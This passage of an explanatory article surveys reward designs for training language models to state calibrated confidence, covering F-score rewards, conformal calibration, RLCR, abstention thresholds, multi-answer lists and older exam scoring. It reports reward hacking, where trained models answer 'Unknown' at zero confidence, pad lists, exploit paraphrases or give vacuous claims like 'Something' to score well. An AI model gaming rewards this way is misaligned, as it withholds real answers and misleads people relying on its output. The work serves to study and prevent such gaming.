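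It is less clear that the F-score itself explains these results. Under the "overall preference" reward, a grading model judges whether a new reply is better than the untrained model's, considering coverage, correctness and necessity together. This reward's win rate was nearly as high as FORK's. When Ryu and colleagues used a different judging prompt, the two methods scored 80.8% and 84.8% on the medical test set, and the preference reward was slightly ahead on HealthBench. FORK's clearer advantage is that it keeps more of the rubric score. With β = 1.25, it reached a rubric score of 35.8%, as high as the ordinary reward's, with a precision of 49.0%. Using a simple average of precision and recall instead of an F-score gave a precision of 55.3% but a rubric score of only 26.2%, because the policy could make up for missing content with more precise sentences.

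The least reliable part of the method is probably the judgement of what is necessary. On 40 sample replies, the training grader's verdicts on necessity correlated at 0.53 with the majority verdicts of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. Still, the credit system found a lot of padding. By deleting the units it marked as unnecessary, the researchers could remove about 40% of all units from the untrained model's replies before the rubric score noticeably fell.

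FORK does less to discourage listing rival answers, because it scores by sentence. "The cause is A, B or C" counts as one unit, as does "The cause is A", so naming two more candidates need not lower precision. It depends on whether the grader treats the sentence as one true disjunction or as three claims, two of them false. Under the factual grader's instructions, a hedge such as "may" still asserts a real effect, so "it does not lower the bar". A model trained on this reward learns to leave out sentences it can't support, but not to show which of the remaining ones it is 60% sure of.

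### Vaguer claims with a target accuracy

Under all the rules so far, the answerer chooses the list. In conformal prediction, a statistical technique, the statistician instead fixes how often the lists should contain the right answer and works out how long they need to be. Each question starts with a series of lists, each containing the one before. For instance, the statistician could add candidates in order of probability, most probable first, until their probabilities add up to some total. The statistician tries different totals on calibration questions with known answers and picks one at which the lists contain the right answer often enough, say 80% of the time. The statistician then uses that total to build lists for new questions of the same kind.

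At a total of 0.80, the answerer in the running example gives "A or B or C" and the beginner gives four names. If the model is overconfident, lists with a total of 0.80 might contain the truth only 60% of the time on the calibration questions, and the total would have to be raised to reach 80%. Because of this adjustment, the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being accurate. But it applies to the average over many questions, and any particular list may be much more or less likely than 80% to contain the answer.

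Jiang and colleagues apply this idea to vague claims in a method they call conformal linguistic calibration. They sample 100 answers to a question from a small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, and group the answers that mean the same thing. They start the list with the most common answer, then add others in order of similarity to it, even if less similar answers are more common. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, then they add 2019 before 2016, because "2019 or 2020" is easier to describe as a range.

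GPT-4o then writes a claim that fits every answer on the list and none of the others. If a respondent thinks the best footballer ever could be Pelé, Maradona or Messi, but not Ronaldo, Zidane or Cruyff, the claim is that the best player comes from South America. If the model answers "Kyiv" when asked where Pepi Litman was born, a much vaguer version is "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine".

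The last step is to choose how vague to be. The written claims don't always become more accurate as they become vaguer, so Jiang and colleagues use a variant called Learn-Then-Test. For each cut-off, they use the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the error rate is above the permitted level, and they keep only the cut-offs for which they can reject it.

The researchers used half of the SimpleQA questions for calibration and half for testing. On the test half, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer. It stayed within the guaranteed range and close to the range's lower limit, which suggests that the claims were not much vaguer than necessary. The same was true for 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, a set based on real Google searches. Simply asking the small model to be less specific worked worse. It tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" whatever level of confidence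 the researchers asked for.

Jiang and colleagues also report that their method took the small model past GPT-4o's accuracy of 38.2% on SimpleQA. This comparison favours the small model, because GPT-4o wrote its vaguer claims and the two models were graded differently. The original grader, which requires the specific answer, scored GPT-4o, while the adapted grader, which doesn't penalise generality, scored the small model. The adapted grader accepts "Living thing" or even "Something" when the gold answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*.

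As a training reward, that grader would have the same fault as mention-counting, since a policy could get full marks by always answering "something". The method avoids this only because the cut-off limits how vague each claim becomes, and that limit is imperfect. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on the rewritten claims and tested it on statements from biographies. It didn't change the founding date of the United States at any confidence level they show. For the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, it wrote "in the year 1994" when it had to be somewhat confident. When it had to be confident, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which gives almost no information and isn't obviously true.

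### What a bare list can reveal

With five candidates, there are only 31 possible lists, or 325 if the order of the names counts. There are infinitely many ways to divide probability among the candidates, so people with different beliefs must sometimes give the same list, whatever the reward.

If the charge is 0.12 per name and the answerer responds to it sensibly, a reader who knows the rule can still infer from "A or B or C" that A, B and C each have a probability of at least 0.12 and that D and E each have at most 0.12. But the probability of the most likely candidate could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.76, and a doctor deciding whether to start treatment for A might well act differently at the two ends of that range.

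Asking again with different charges narrows the range for each name's probability. The answerer in the running example would name nobody at a charge of 0.60, A at 0.30, A and B at 0.18, three names at 0.12, four at 0.07 and all five at 0.03. These lists show that A's probability is between 0.30 and 0.60, B's between 0.18 and 0.30, and so on down to E's, between 0.03 and 0.07. Enough charges would determine the probabilities to any desired precision.

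It is quicker for the answerer to state the probabilities once and let the grader make the lists. Suppose the grader draws a charge at random between 0 and 1, names every option whose stated probability is above it, and pays the answerer for that list. If option i is right, the average payment over all possible charges is

qᵢ − ½ Σ qⱼ²

where the q's are the stated probabilities. This is half the Brier score plus one half. Whatever the charge turns out to be, the answerer wants the list to contain exactly the options whose real probability exceeds it, and the only way to be sure of that is to state the real probabilities.

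## Rewarding a correct answer and an honest confidence together

In the simplest format, the answerer gives one answer and a single confidence, which is the probability that the answer is right, as in "A, 0.50". The grader checks the answer against the gold answer and applies a scoring rule to the confidence. Unlike a weather forecaster, the answerer also chooses the claim being scored.

### Why a proper rule alone rewards wrong answers

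Write p for the probability that the answer is right, q for the confidence the answerer states, and c for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a single claim, researchers usually write the Brier score as −(q − c)², which is half the total over the two options "right" and "wrong". An honest answerer states q = p and expects

−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p)

This expected score reaches its maximum of 0 at both p = 1 and p = 0. In the running example, "A, 0.50" has an expected score of −0.25, while "E, 0.05" has −0.048. A nonsense answer with zero confidence always scores 0. All three replies state an honest confidence, so propriety doesn't prevent the worse answers from scoring higher. The log score has the same flaw, because an honest answerer's expected score is again 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between.

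Models do learn to exploit this. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, with the log score or the Brier score as its only reward. They trained it separately on two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K), on questions that require combining facts from several supplied texts (HotpotQA), and on a version of HotpotQA with two of those texts removed at random. The results are split by dataset and difficulty into ten subsets, and under either rule accuracy was at most 0.03% in every subset. The same model trained only for correctness answered 95.4% of the easy BigMath questions and 65.7% of the hard HotpotQA questions correctly.

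### Training only the confidence

One solution is to train only the model's stated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, then treats that answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence that follows, so the model can no longer raise its reward by answering badly. The reward is the log score, with confidences kept slightly away from 0 and 1 so that it stays finite.

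Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA left its accuracy at 63.1% but reduced its expected calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023. To compute this error, replies are grouped by stated confidence, and the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group is averaged. Before training, the model's confidence was therefore off by about 35 percentage points on average.

Calibrated answers can still be uninformative, so the team also used AUROC to measure how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.50 means the confidences don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Training raised AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859.

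The results were less consistent on unfamiliar questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA it barely changed, from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do something similar with the Brier score but without reinforcement learning. Before stating its confidence, a model assigns a probability to each number it could write, from 0% to 100%. Their method calculates the squared error for each number, averages these errors using the model's probabilities, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average. Training used 2,000 questions and took four minutes. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the calibration error fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions. On datasets not used in training, it fell from 0.190 to 0.039 for TriviaQA,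 but only from 0.147 to 0.139 for StrategyQA.

Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA. The method gives no incentive to answer badly, so accuracy probably fell because answers and confidences depend on the same weights. Neither method tries to improve the answers, so a designer who wants better answers has to reward correctness too.

### Adding a point for being right

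Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for a right answer to the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². Because c is either 0 or 1, c² equals c, and the formula multiplies out to 2qc − q². Its expected value is therefore

2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

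The last term is the loss from misreporting, which is zero only when q = p. An honest answerer is left with p², which grows with p, so the best reply is the answer most likely to be right, together with its real probability.

The table gives expected rewards in the running example.

| Reply | Brier score alone | One point plus Brier (RLCR) | One point plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A", 0.50 | −0.250 | 0.250 | −0.193 |
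| "A", 0.90 | −0.410 | 0.090 | −0.704 |
| "B", 0.20 | −0.160 | 0.040 | −0.300 |
| "E", 0.05 | −0.048 | 0.003 | −0.149 |
| Nonsense, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows that the log score can't simply replace the Brier score. As p rises, an honest answerer's expected reward changes at a rate equal to the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at that confidence. Under RLCR this difference is 2p, which is never negative. With one point plus the log score, it is 1 + ln p − ln(1 − p). This is negative whenever p is below about 0.27, and it falls without limit as p approaches zero, because a right answer given with almost no confidence brings an enormous penalty.

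The expected reward rises back above zero only when p reaches about 65%, so anyone less sure than that does best by giving a nonsense answer with zero confidence. With a five-point bonus, better answers would earn less only where p is below 0.7%, but no finite bonus removes that range completely.

Damani and colleagues tried both versions on an artificial task with Qwen2.5-7B. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer "−1" with zero confidence. With the log version, the model gave that answer almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier version, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. The researchers had designed the task to keep the model unsure. On HotpotQA, the log version didn't collapse.

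### Which rewards protect accuracy

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They require that honesty is always a best policy and that an honest answerer's expected reward never falls as p rises. For smooth f and g, this is true exactly when three conditions hold:

1. At every q, q × f′(q) + (1 − q) × g′(q) = 0, where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g. Someone whose real probability is q then gains nothing by shifting the stated number slightly.
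2. As q rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. As q approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one, or f(0) ≥ g(0).

Conditions 1 and 2 make the rule proper, and condition 3 protects accuracy. Comparing f and g at zero confidence is enough because condition 2 means the gap between them can only widen as confidence rises. If the slopes are also never zero between the two ends of the confidence range, no other report does as well as the honest one.

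RLCR only just passes, because f(0) and g(0), the scores for a right and a wrong answer given with zero confidence, are both 0. The Brier score alone fails because the right answer then scores −1 and the wrong one 0. RLCR with its Brier term doubled fails for the same reason. An honest answerer with probability p of being right then expects a score of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.50. Below that point, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence is the better choice, since it scores 0. If the reward is one point for a correct answer plus the log score, the cut-off is 65%.

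These cut-offs predict that the log version should do more damage than the doubled Brier version, and that both should do most damage on hard questions. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct on HotpotQA-Modified, in percent, fits both predictions:

| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| One point plus doubled Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
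| One point plus log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

By the end of training, a model with an unsafe reward could reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The other datasets show that an incentive doesn't determine how training will go. On DeepMath-103K, both unsafe rewards brought accuracy down to 0.04% or less. On HotpotQA with all its texts, neither reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. On the hard BigMath questions, a model trained for correctness got only 32.3% right, so there must have been many questions worth abandoning, yet the doubled Brier version still reached 31.9%. A designer who tested an unsafe reward only on BigMath might have thought it harmless.

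The log score can also be made safe in practice. Tan and colleagues gave it a weight of about 0.19 and set the minimum confidence at about 0.005, where a right answer still earned slightly more reward than a wrong one. In all ten subsets, accuracy stayed within about 1.2 percentage points of the level reached by training for correctness alone.

### Deriving the reward from abstention

Replying "Unknown" is only a fault if the designer wanted an attempt. Where mistakes are costly, a designer may prefer a model that abstains when it is unsure. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a test for this in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold stated in the instructions. The expected score from answering is

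p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. At a threshold of 0.50 a mistake costs one point, and at 0.90 it costs nine.

A test with one threshold only shows whether the answerer's confidence is above or below it. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried to get round this by putting a different random threshold in each training prompt, but their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, refused about equally often whatever the threshold. It refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

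They then had the model state a confidence q and let the grader apply every threshold to it, counting the model as answering when q is at least t and as abstaining otherwise. The tests need rescaling before they can be averaged into a Brier-type reward. Multiplying all the points in a test by 2(1 − t) leaves the best decision unchanged. A right answer then earns 2(1 − t), abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −2t. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only those up to q contribute, and the averages are

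right answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q²

wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

These are the RLCR rewards, since 2q − q² equals 1 − (1 − q)². Wu and colleagues use points of +1, 2t − 1 and −1, which give the same average. The random charge for naming an option, which turned lists into a Brier score, works the same way. Apart from the factor of 2, the answerer loses t points for entering an answer and gains one point if it is right.

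Averaging the original tests without rescaling gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This reward meets all three of Tan and colleagues' conditions, even though its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. An unlimited penalty can therefore weaken the incentive for accuracy when it applies to right answers given with low confidence, as with the log score, but not when it applies only to wrong answers given with high confidence. Meeting the conditions still doesn't guarantee good training. With this reward, their model got 33.1% of the easy DeepMath-103K questions right, compared with 53.1% when trained for correctness alone.

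Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted average of abstention tests across thresholds, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. Choosing between safe rewards therefore partly means choosing which thresholds matter most. In their experiments, rewards that put more weight on low thresholds tended to produce more overconfident models.

Wu and colleagues trained their model on mathematics problems with the evenly weighted reward. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, it reached 39.5% accuracy and a smoothed calibration error of 0.177, compared with 36.1% and 0.560 after training for correctness alone. On SimpleQA's unfamiliar factual questions, the error was 0.459, down from 0.821 for the original model and close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451. But the trained model was still badly overconfident. It got only 5.8% of these questions right,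 so stating a confidence of 6% every time would have brought the error close to zero. Its confidence did distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than before, with AUROC rising from 0.561 to 0.704.

### RLCR's results

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, which gave the model good reason to be unsure. Each reply contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the gold answer exactly.

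The table compares this with other training methods. The last two columns are averages over six unfamiliar datasets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
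| Correctness only, plus a second model that judges confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0.00 | – | 0% | 0.00 |
| Brier score only, answer left out of training | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.25 |
| One point plus log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.68 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as its share of wrong answers, as expected from a model that always reports complete certainty. Nearly all its stated confidences were above 0.9. On unfamiliar questions, this training made calibration worse. RLCR greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, but on unfamiliar questions its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

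Training on the Brier score alone produced perfect calibration and no right answers, so a low calibration error means little unless accuracy is also reported. Leaving the answer out of the training prevented this collapse, but the confidences hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53). Bani-Harouni and colleagues got much better results with a frozen answer. Damani and colleagues suspect that their version did worse because it started from a model already trained for correctness.

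The request for an analysis explains little of RLCR's gain. Adding it to the prompt of the model trained for correctness reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the request.

The benefit varied with the model and the subject. For Qwen3-8B, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for correctness training. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. On unfamiliar subjects, it reduced the error from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy was 50.9% instead of 52.5%.

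### One answer with a price instead of a list

RLCR discourages lists only if the correctness check rejects them. Under an exact-match check, "A or B or C" is always wrong, and the best reply is "A, 0.50". If the check accepts any reply that mentions the right answer, the same list is right with probability 0.85. Stating that confidence gives an expected reward of 0.85², or about 0.72, nearly three times as much as "A, 0.50". A list of every possible answer, with a confidence of 1, is perfectly calibrated and gets the maximum reward every time.

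A correctness check can unintentionally accept lists of answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues count a TriviaQA answer as right if its word-level F1 score is above 0.5. If the gold answer is "Travis Barker", then "Travis Barker or Tommy Lee" scores 0.57 and passes. This gave the model no incentive to list answers in their experiment because they didn't train the answers, but it would if someone added a point for correctness and kept the check.

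With a strict check, the answerer has to commit to one option and state a confidence in it. The expert who gives A a probability of 0.50 then expects a reward of 0.25, and the beginner who thinks all five candidates equally likely expects 0.04. Under mention-counting, both got the full point. The reader also learns how confident the answerer is.

But the reader no longer learns what else the answer might be. A model that gives A a probability of 0.50 does best to reply "A, 0.50", whether it gives B a probability of 0.49 or spreads the other half over ten candidates. A doctor who reads "appendicitis, 0.50" can't tell whether to test for a kidney stone. The reward gives the model no reason to mention the kidney stone, and if the model included it in the answer, it would lose the point for being correct.

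Asking the same question repeatedly recovers some of the alternatives, because a model that samples its replies will sometimes give B as its answer. Damani and colleagues did this and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. If at most one of the answers can be correct, the total should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, where the model could be highly confident in one answer in one reply and in a conflicting answer in another.

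## Lists with a probability on each option

The doctor who reads "appendicitis, 0.50" would also learn about the kidney stone if the reward covered every option and not just one. Suppose the answerer may list as many options as it likes, each with a probability. The grader applies the RLCR reward to every listed option and adds up the results:

reward = Σ [cᵢ − (qᵢ − cᵢ)²]

Here qᵢ is the probability stated for option i, and cᵢ is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. A higher qᵢ gains more points if the option is right and loses more if it is wrong.

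When exactly one answer is right, this total equals the full Brier score plus one. The full score treats an unlisted option as having a probability of zero. If that option is wrong, it changes neither score. If it is right, the full score deducts a point, while the summed reward just doesn't add the point for a right answer. Because the difference is always one point, reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score under both rules.

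An option listed with its true probability adds the square of that probability to the expected reward, as a single answer does under RLCR. The gain falls to zero when the stated probability is twice the true one, and anything higher reduces the expected reward.

| Reply | Expected summed reward | Expected reward for counting mentions |
|---|---|---|
| A at 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C at 0.30 each | 0.240 | 0.85 |
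| A 0.50, B 0.20, C 0.15 | 0.313 | 0.85 |
| All five at their real probabilities | 0.325 | 1.00 |
| All five at 0.20 each | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| All five at 1.00 each | −3.000 | 1.00 |

Listing E at its real probability of 0.05 raises the expected reward by 0.0025, a twentieth of what mention-counting gives for the same name. Listing it at 0.10 adds nothing, and listing it at 0.20 lowers the expected reward by 0.02. An absurd option, such as Beethoven in the question about the drummer, adds nothing when listed at zero and loses points at any higher probability.

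The reward now depends on the probabilities as well as the names. Listing A, B and C at 0.30 each earns slightly less than listing A alone, while listing the same three names with honest probabilities earns a quarter more than A alone.

Unlikely options add so little to the score that a small penalty for length would remove them. With a penalty of 0.005 per name, the answerer would drop every option with a probability below about 7%, which removes E but keeps D. Under mention-counting, the same penalty would remove only options below 0.5%.

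### Small changes that bring padding back

A designer might average the squared errors instead of adding them, to put long and short lists on the same scale. If the reward is the negative of the average squared error, A alone at 0.50 has an expected reward of −0.25, and the full list with honest probabilities has −0.135. Adding 95 absurd names at probability zero would raise that to about −0.007. Each unlikely option is an easy question that the answerer can score well on by saying "almost certainly not", and the average mixes these with the hard one.

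Adding up the squared errors without the point for being right has the opposite effect. Each option listed with its honest probability p lowers the expected score by p(1 − p), so the best reply is an empty list. Averaging the whole reward over the list, including the point, gives 0.25 for A alone and 0.065 for all five, so the answerer does best to name only the option it thinks most likely. The rule needs both the point for each right option and a sum over the list.

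Another possible change is to add a separate bonus for any list that contains the gold answer. This would reward the answerer just for mentioning it, whatever probability they gave it. The existing point for being right doesn't do this, because it only cancels the squared error of 1 that a right option incurs at a probability of zero. If a question has 1,000 equally likely candidates, someone who lists them all at 0.001 each earns 0.001 under the summed reward, which is about right for how little they know. With an extra one-point bonus, the same list earns 1.001. If every reply must contain the same number of names, however, the bonus can't reward longer lists and can only encourage the answerer to choose the most likely names.

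Paraphrases can inflate the expected reward even when the formula is right. If a grader accepts both "Travis Barker" and "Barker, the drummer" as correct, an answerer who is 50% sure can list both at 0.50 and expect a reward of 0.50, instead of 0.25 for listing one. Requiring the probabilities to total no more than 1 doesn't prevent this. A hundred wordings of the same answer at 0.01 each have an expected reward of 0.99, three times that of the honest list of five candidates.

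The grader can prevent this by merging equivalent answers and adding their probabilities before it scores them. The hundred wordings then become a single claim at 1.00, which scores zero on average when the real probability is 0.50. Exact matching also stops the same answer from being credited more than once, because only one wording can match, but the stated probabilities then depend partly on a guess about how the gold answer is worded. Even if the diagnosis were certain, the probability on "kidney stone" would have to allow for the gold answer being "renal calculus".

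### Partial knowledge in exams

Examiners faced the same problem long before language models. A student who can rule out options D and E but can't choose among the rest has partial knowledge, and right-or-wrong marking gives no direct credit for it.

In the mid-1950s, Coombs, Milholland and Womer proposed asking students to cross out the options they believed to be wrong. In *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, Massengill and Shuford (1966) set out the scores for a three-option question, on a scale from 0 to 1. Crossing out both wrong answers earns 1, crossing out one earns 0.75, and crossing out none earns 0.50. A student who crosses out the right answer gets 0.25 if they also cross out a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

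On another scale, this rule gives one point for each wrong answer crossed out and deducts two for crossing out the right one. The best strategy is to cross out every option with a probability below 1/3. With five options, the penalty becomes four points and the cut-off 0.20, which gives the same incentives as deducting 0.20 for each name left on the list. In the running example, the student would cross out C, D and E and could either keep B or cross it out, since its probability equals the cut-off. Massengill and Shuford concluded that methods with only a few possible responses can't reliably distinguish a guess from real knowledge.

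They preferred to ask for the probabilities. Toda in Japan, de Finetti and van Naerssen in Europe, and Roby in the United States had each worked out ways to score them in the early 1960s. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) developed the general theory and called strictly proper procedures "admissible".

In *Cybernetic Testing*, Shuford (1967) describes a version that ran on a computer screen. Each of four answers had a line showing its probability and a number showing the score the student would get if that answer was right. The student raised or lowered a line with a light pen, and the computer adjusted the others to keep the total the same. On one question, a student reduced Abraham Lincoln and John Adams to zero, put most of the probability on Warren Harding and the rest on Benjamin Harrison, and scored 0.96 when Harding proved right.

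Shuford reports that in a paper version for college students, probability scoring raised split-half reliability, the agreement between scores on two halves of a test, from 0.6–0.7 to about 0.9. Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978) found a smaller advantage in a larger experiment, described in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*. They gave 507 students fact sheets on obscure subjects such as Kentucky rifles. Each sheet had enough information to rule out one to four of the five options. A third of the students then stated probabilities, a third ranked the options, and a third chose one answer.

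If everyone had used the methods perfectly, the reliability would have been 1.0 for probabilities, 0.73 for rankings and 0.56 for single choices. In practice, probabilities and rankings were about equally reliable, even after Poizner and colleagues excluded two students who had clearly misunderstood the system or refused to cooperate. To match either method, a 25-question test with single choices would have needed 13 to 16 more questions. Most of the practical gain therefore came from learning how students ranked the options. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997) also found that no method was best for every kind of test content.

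These tests supply the options, but Shuford and colleagues also dealt with questions where students must think of their own answers. Massengill and Shuford argue that such a student is in effect writing a multiple-choice question. A student who thinks of two possible answers needs to give probabilities to three options: the two answers and the possibility that neither is correct.

Shuford and colleagues say that a minor modification of an admissible scoring system is enough for this case. Tan and colleagues restate the modification for language models. The model gives N answers, each with a confidence, and gets a constant bonus if the right answer is among them. The example with 1,000 candidates shows that this is safe only if the model can't increase N.

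### Training a model to give three answers

Puri and colleagues extended RLCR to a fixed number of answers, K, which was three in their main experiments. Their reward adds up the right answers but averages the squared errors:

reward = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Regrouping the terms shows how this differs from the summed rule:

reward = (1 − 1/K) × (number of right answers) + (1/K) × (summed reward)

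With three answers, counting mentions gets two thirds of the weight and the honest rule gets one third. If the answerer in the running example could choose how many names to list, the expected reward would rise from 0.25 for A alone to 0.67 for three names and 0.87 for all five. Adding absurd names, each given a probability of zero, would push it towards 1.

The model couldn't exploit this because the required format had exactly three slots. Puri and colleagues also cancelled the whole reward if two answers were identical after normalisation. On questions with one gold answer, a reply lost the reward for correct formatting if its confidences totalled more than 1. Exact matching also prevented the model from fitting two diagnoses into one slot. Within these limits, the best reply names the three most likely candidates and states their real probabilities.

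The confidences do little to limit what the model lists. Another version, trained only on the number of right answers and without confidences, found almost exactly as many right answers on all three datasets. Readers can use the confidences to judge how seriously to take each name, including the filler that a model must add when it is already 95% sure of one answer.

The team trained Qwen3-8B separately on three kinds of question. Each DDXPlus question describes a patient's symptoms and history, and its gold answer is a list of plausible diagnoses. Each HotpotQA-Modified question has one gold answer, but some of the evidence is removed. MBPP contains short programming tasks that many different programs can solve.

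The table compares ordinary RLCR, sampled three times, with the version that gives three answers in one reply. The first number in each cell is for ordinary RLCR.

| Dataset | Right answers out of three | Accuracy of one answer | Calibration error of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| HotpotQA-Modified | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 0.13 → 0.31 |
| MBPP | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 0.53 → 0.37 |

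For the three-answer version, the last two columns refer to the first answer, which the model usually treats as the most likely. The paper's formula defines the first measure as a share of the three answers, but the MBPP figures exceed 1, so they must be counts. The DDXPlus figures are probably counts too. If they were shares, 77% of all answers would be right but only 43% of first answers, so the second and third answers would have to be right 94% of the time.

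On HotpotQA-Modified, the first measure gives credit for a correct answer anywhere among three guesses, so it can rise without the model knowing more. The model's best guess was right about as often as before, but it stopped repeating guesses. Only about 62% of ordinary RLCR's sampled answers were distinct. Among models trained for correctness alone, coverage was 0.17 for three samples from the single-answer model, 0.23 when the researchers asked that model for three answers in one reply, and 0.27 for the model trained to give three. More than half of the gain therefore came from asking for three answers at once.

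On DDXPlus, coverage was wider but the first answer was less accurate, possibly because the reward gives a correct diagnosis the same credit in third place as in first. The single-answer model would be better for a doctor who reads only the first answer.

Results on MBPP improved on both measures, but paraphrase may account for some of the extra right answers. Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ. One of their examples of diversity is a set of three programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The first converts both numbers to text and compares the lengths, and the third does the same but stores the text before comparing. Both earn credit, though a programmer would consider them the same solution. But paraphrase can't explain the rise in first-answer accuracy from 27% to 48%.

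### Why the confidences went wrong on one dataset

Calibration on HotpotQA-Modified was poor because the model tended to make its three confidences total 1. A total of 1 means that the right answer is certain to be on the list, but it was there only 27% of the time. Puri and colleagues' rule penalised totals above 1 but allowed lower ones, and they report that the model rarely explored lower totals in training.

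If the model was overconfident throughout, a calibration error of 0.31 and an accuracy of 19% mean that its first answers had an average confidence of about 50%. The same habit would have done little harm on DDXPlus, where a reply contained an average of 0.77 right answers, which is close to 1.

Averaging may have made overstated confidence harder to correct. Overstating one confidence by 0.31 lowers the reward by 0.31², or about 0.10, under single-answer RLCR, but by only a third of that when the reward averages over three answers. Including the right answer in any slot adds at least two thirds of a point, even at a confidence of zero.

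Averaging the scores of all the answers also makes the results look better than they are. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model's average Brier score was −0.22 for first answers but −0.12 for all three together, because its second and third answers were mostly wrong and low confidence in a wrong answer scores well. Puri and colleagues warn against comparing these pooled scores with those of single-answer models. The first-answer columns in the table avoid this problem.

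### Letting the model choose the length

A list of variable length can itself show how unsure the model is. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, ask a model for all the answers it considers possible, with probabilities that must total 1. On questions without a fixed set of options, the list includes "None of the above", which has the same role as Massengill and Shuford's answer that the student hasn't thought of. The answer with the highest probability counts as the model's final answer and earns the ordinary RLCR reward. If the probabilities don't total 1, the reward is −1.

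Under this reward, extra names earn nothing, because only the top answer and its confidence affect the score. But how the model divides the remaining probability doesn't affect the score either. "A 0.50, B 0.20, C 0.15, D 0.10, E 0.05" and "A 0.50, E 0.45, B 0.05" earn the same, although the second would send a doctor to test for the wrong disease. The summed reward would give them 0.325 and 0.11, respectively.

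Even so, writing out the distribution made the confidence in the top answer better calibrated. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with three formats and tested it on HotpotQA questions, this time without supporting paragraphs, and on diagnoses from clinical case reports. The average calibration error was 0.254 with a single confidence, 0.153 with two guesses and a probability for each, and 0.093 with a full distribution. Accuracy stayed between 33% and 34%.

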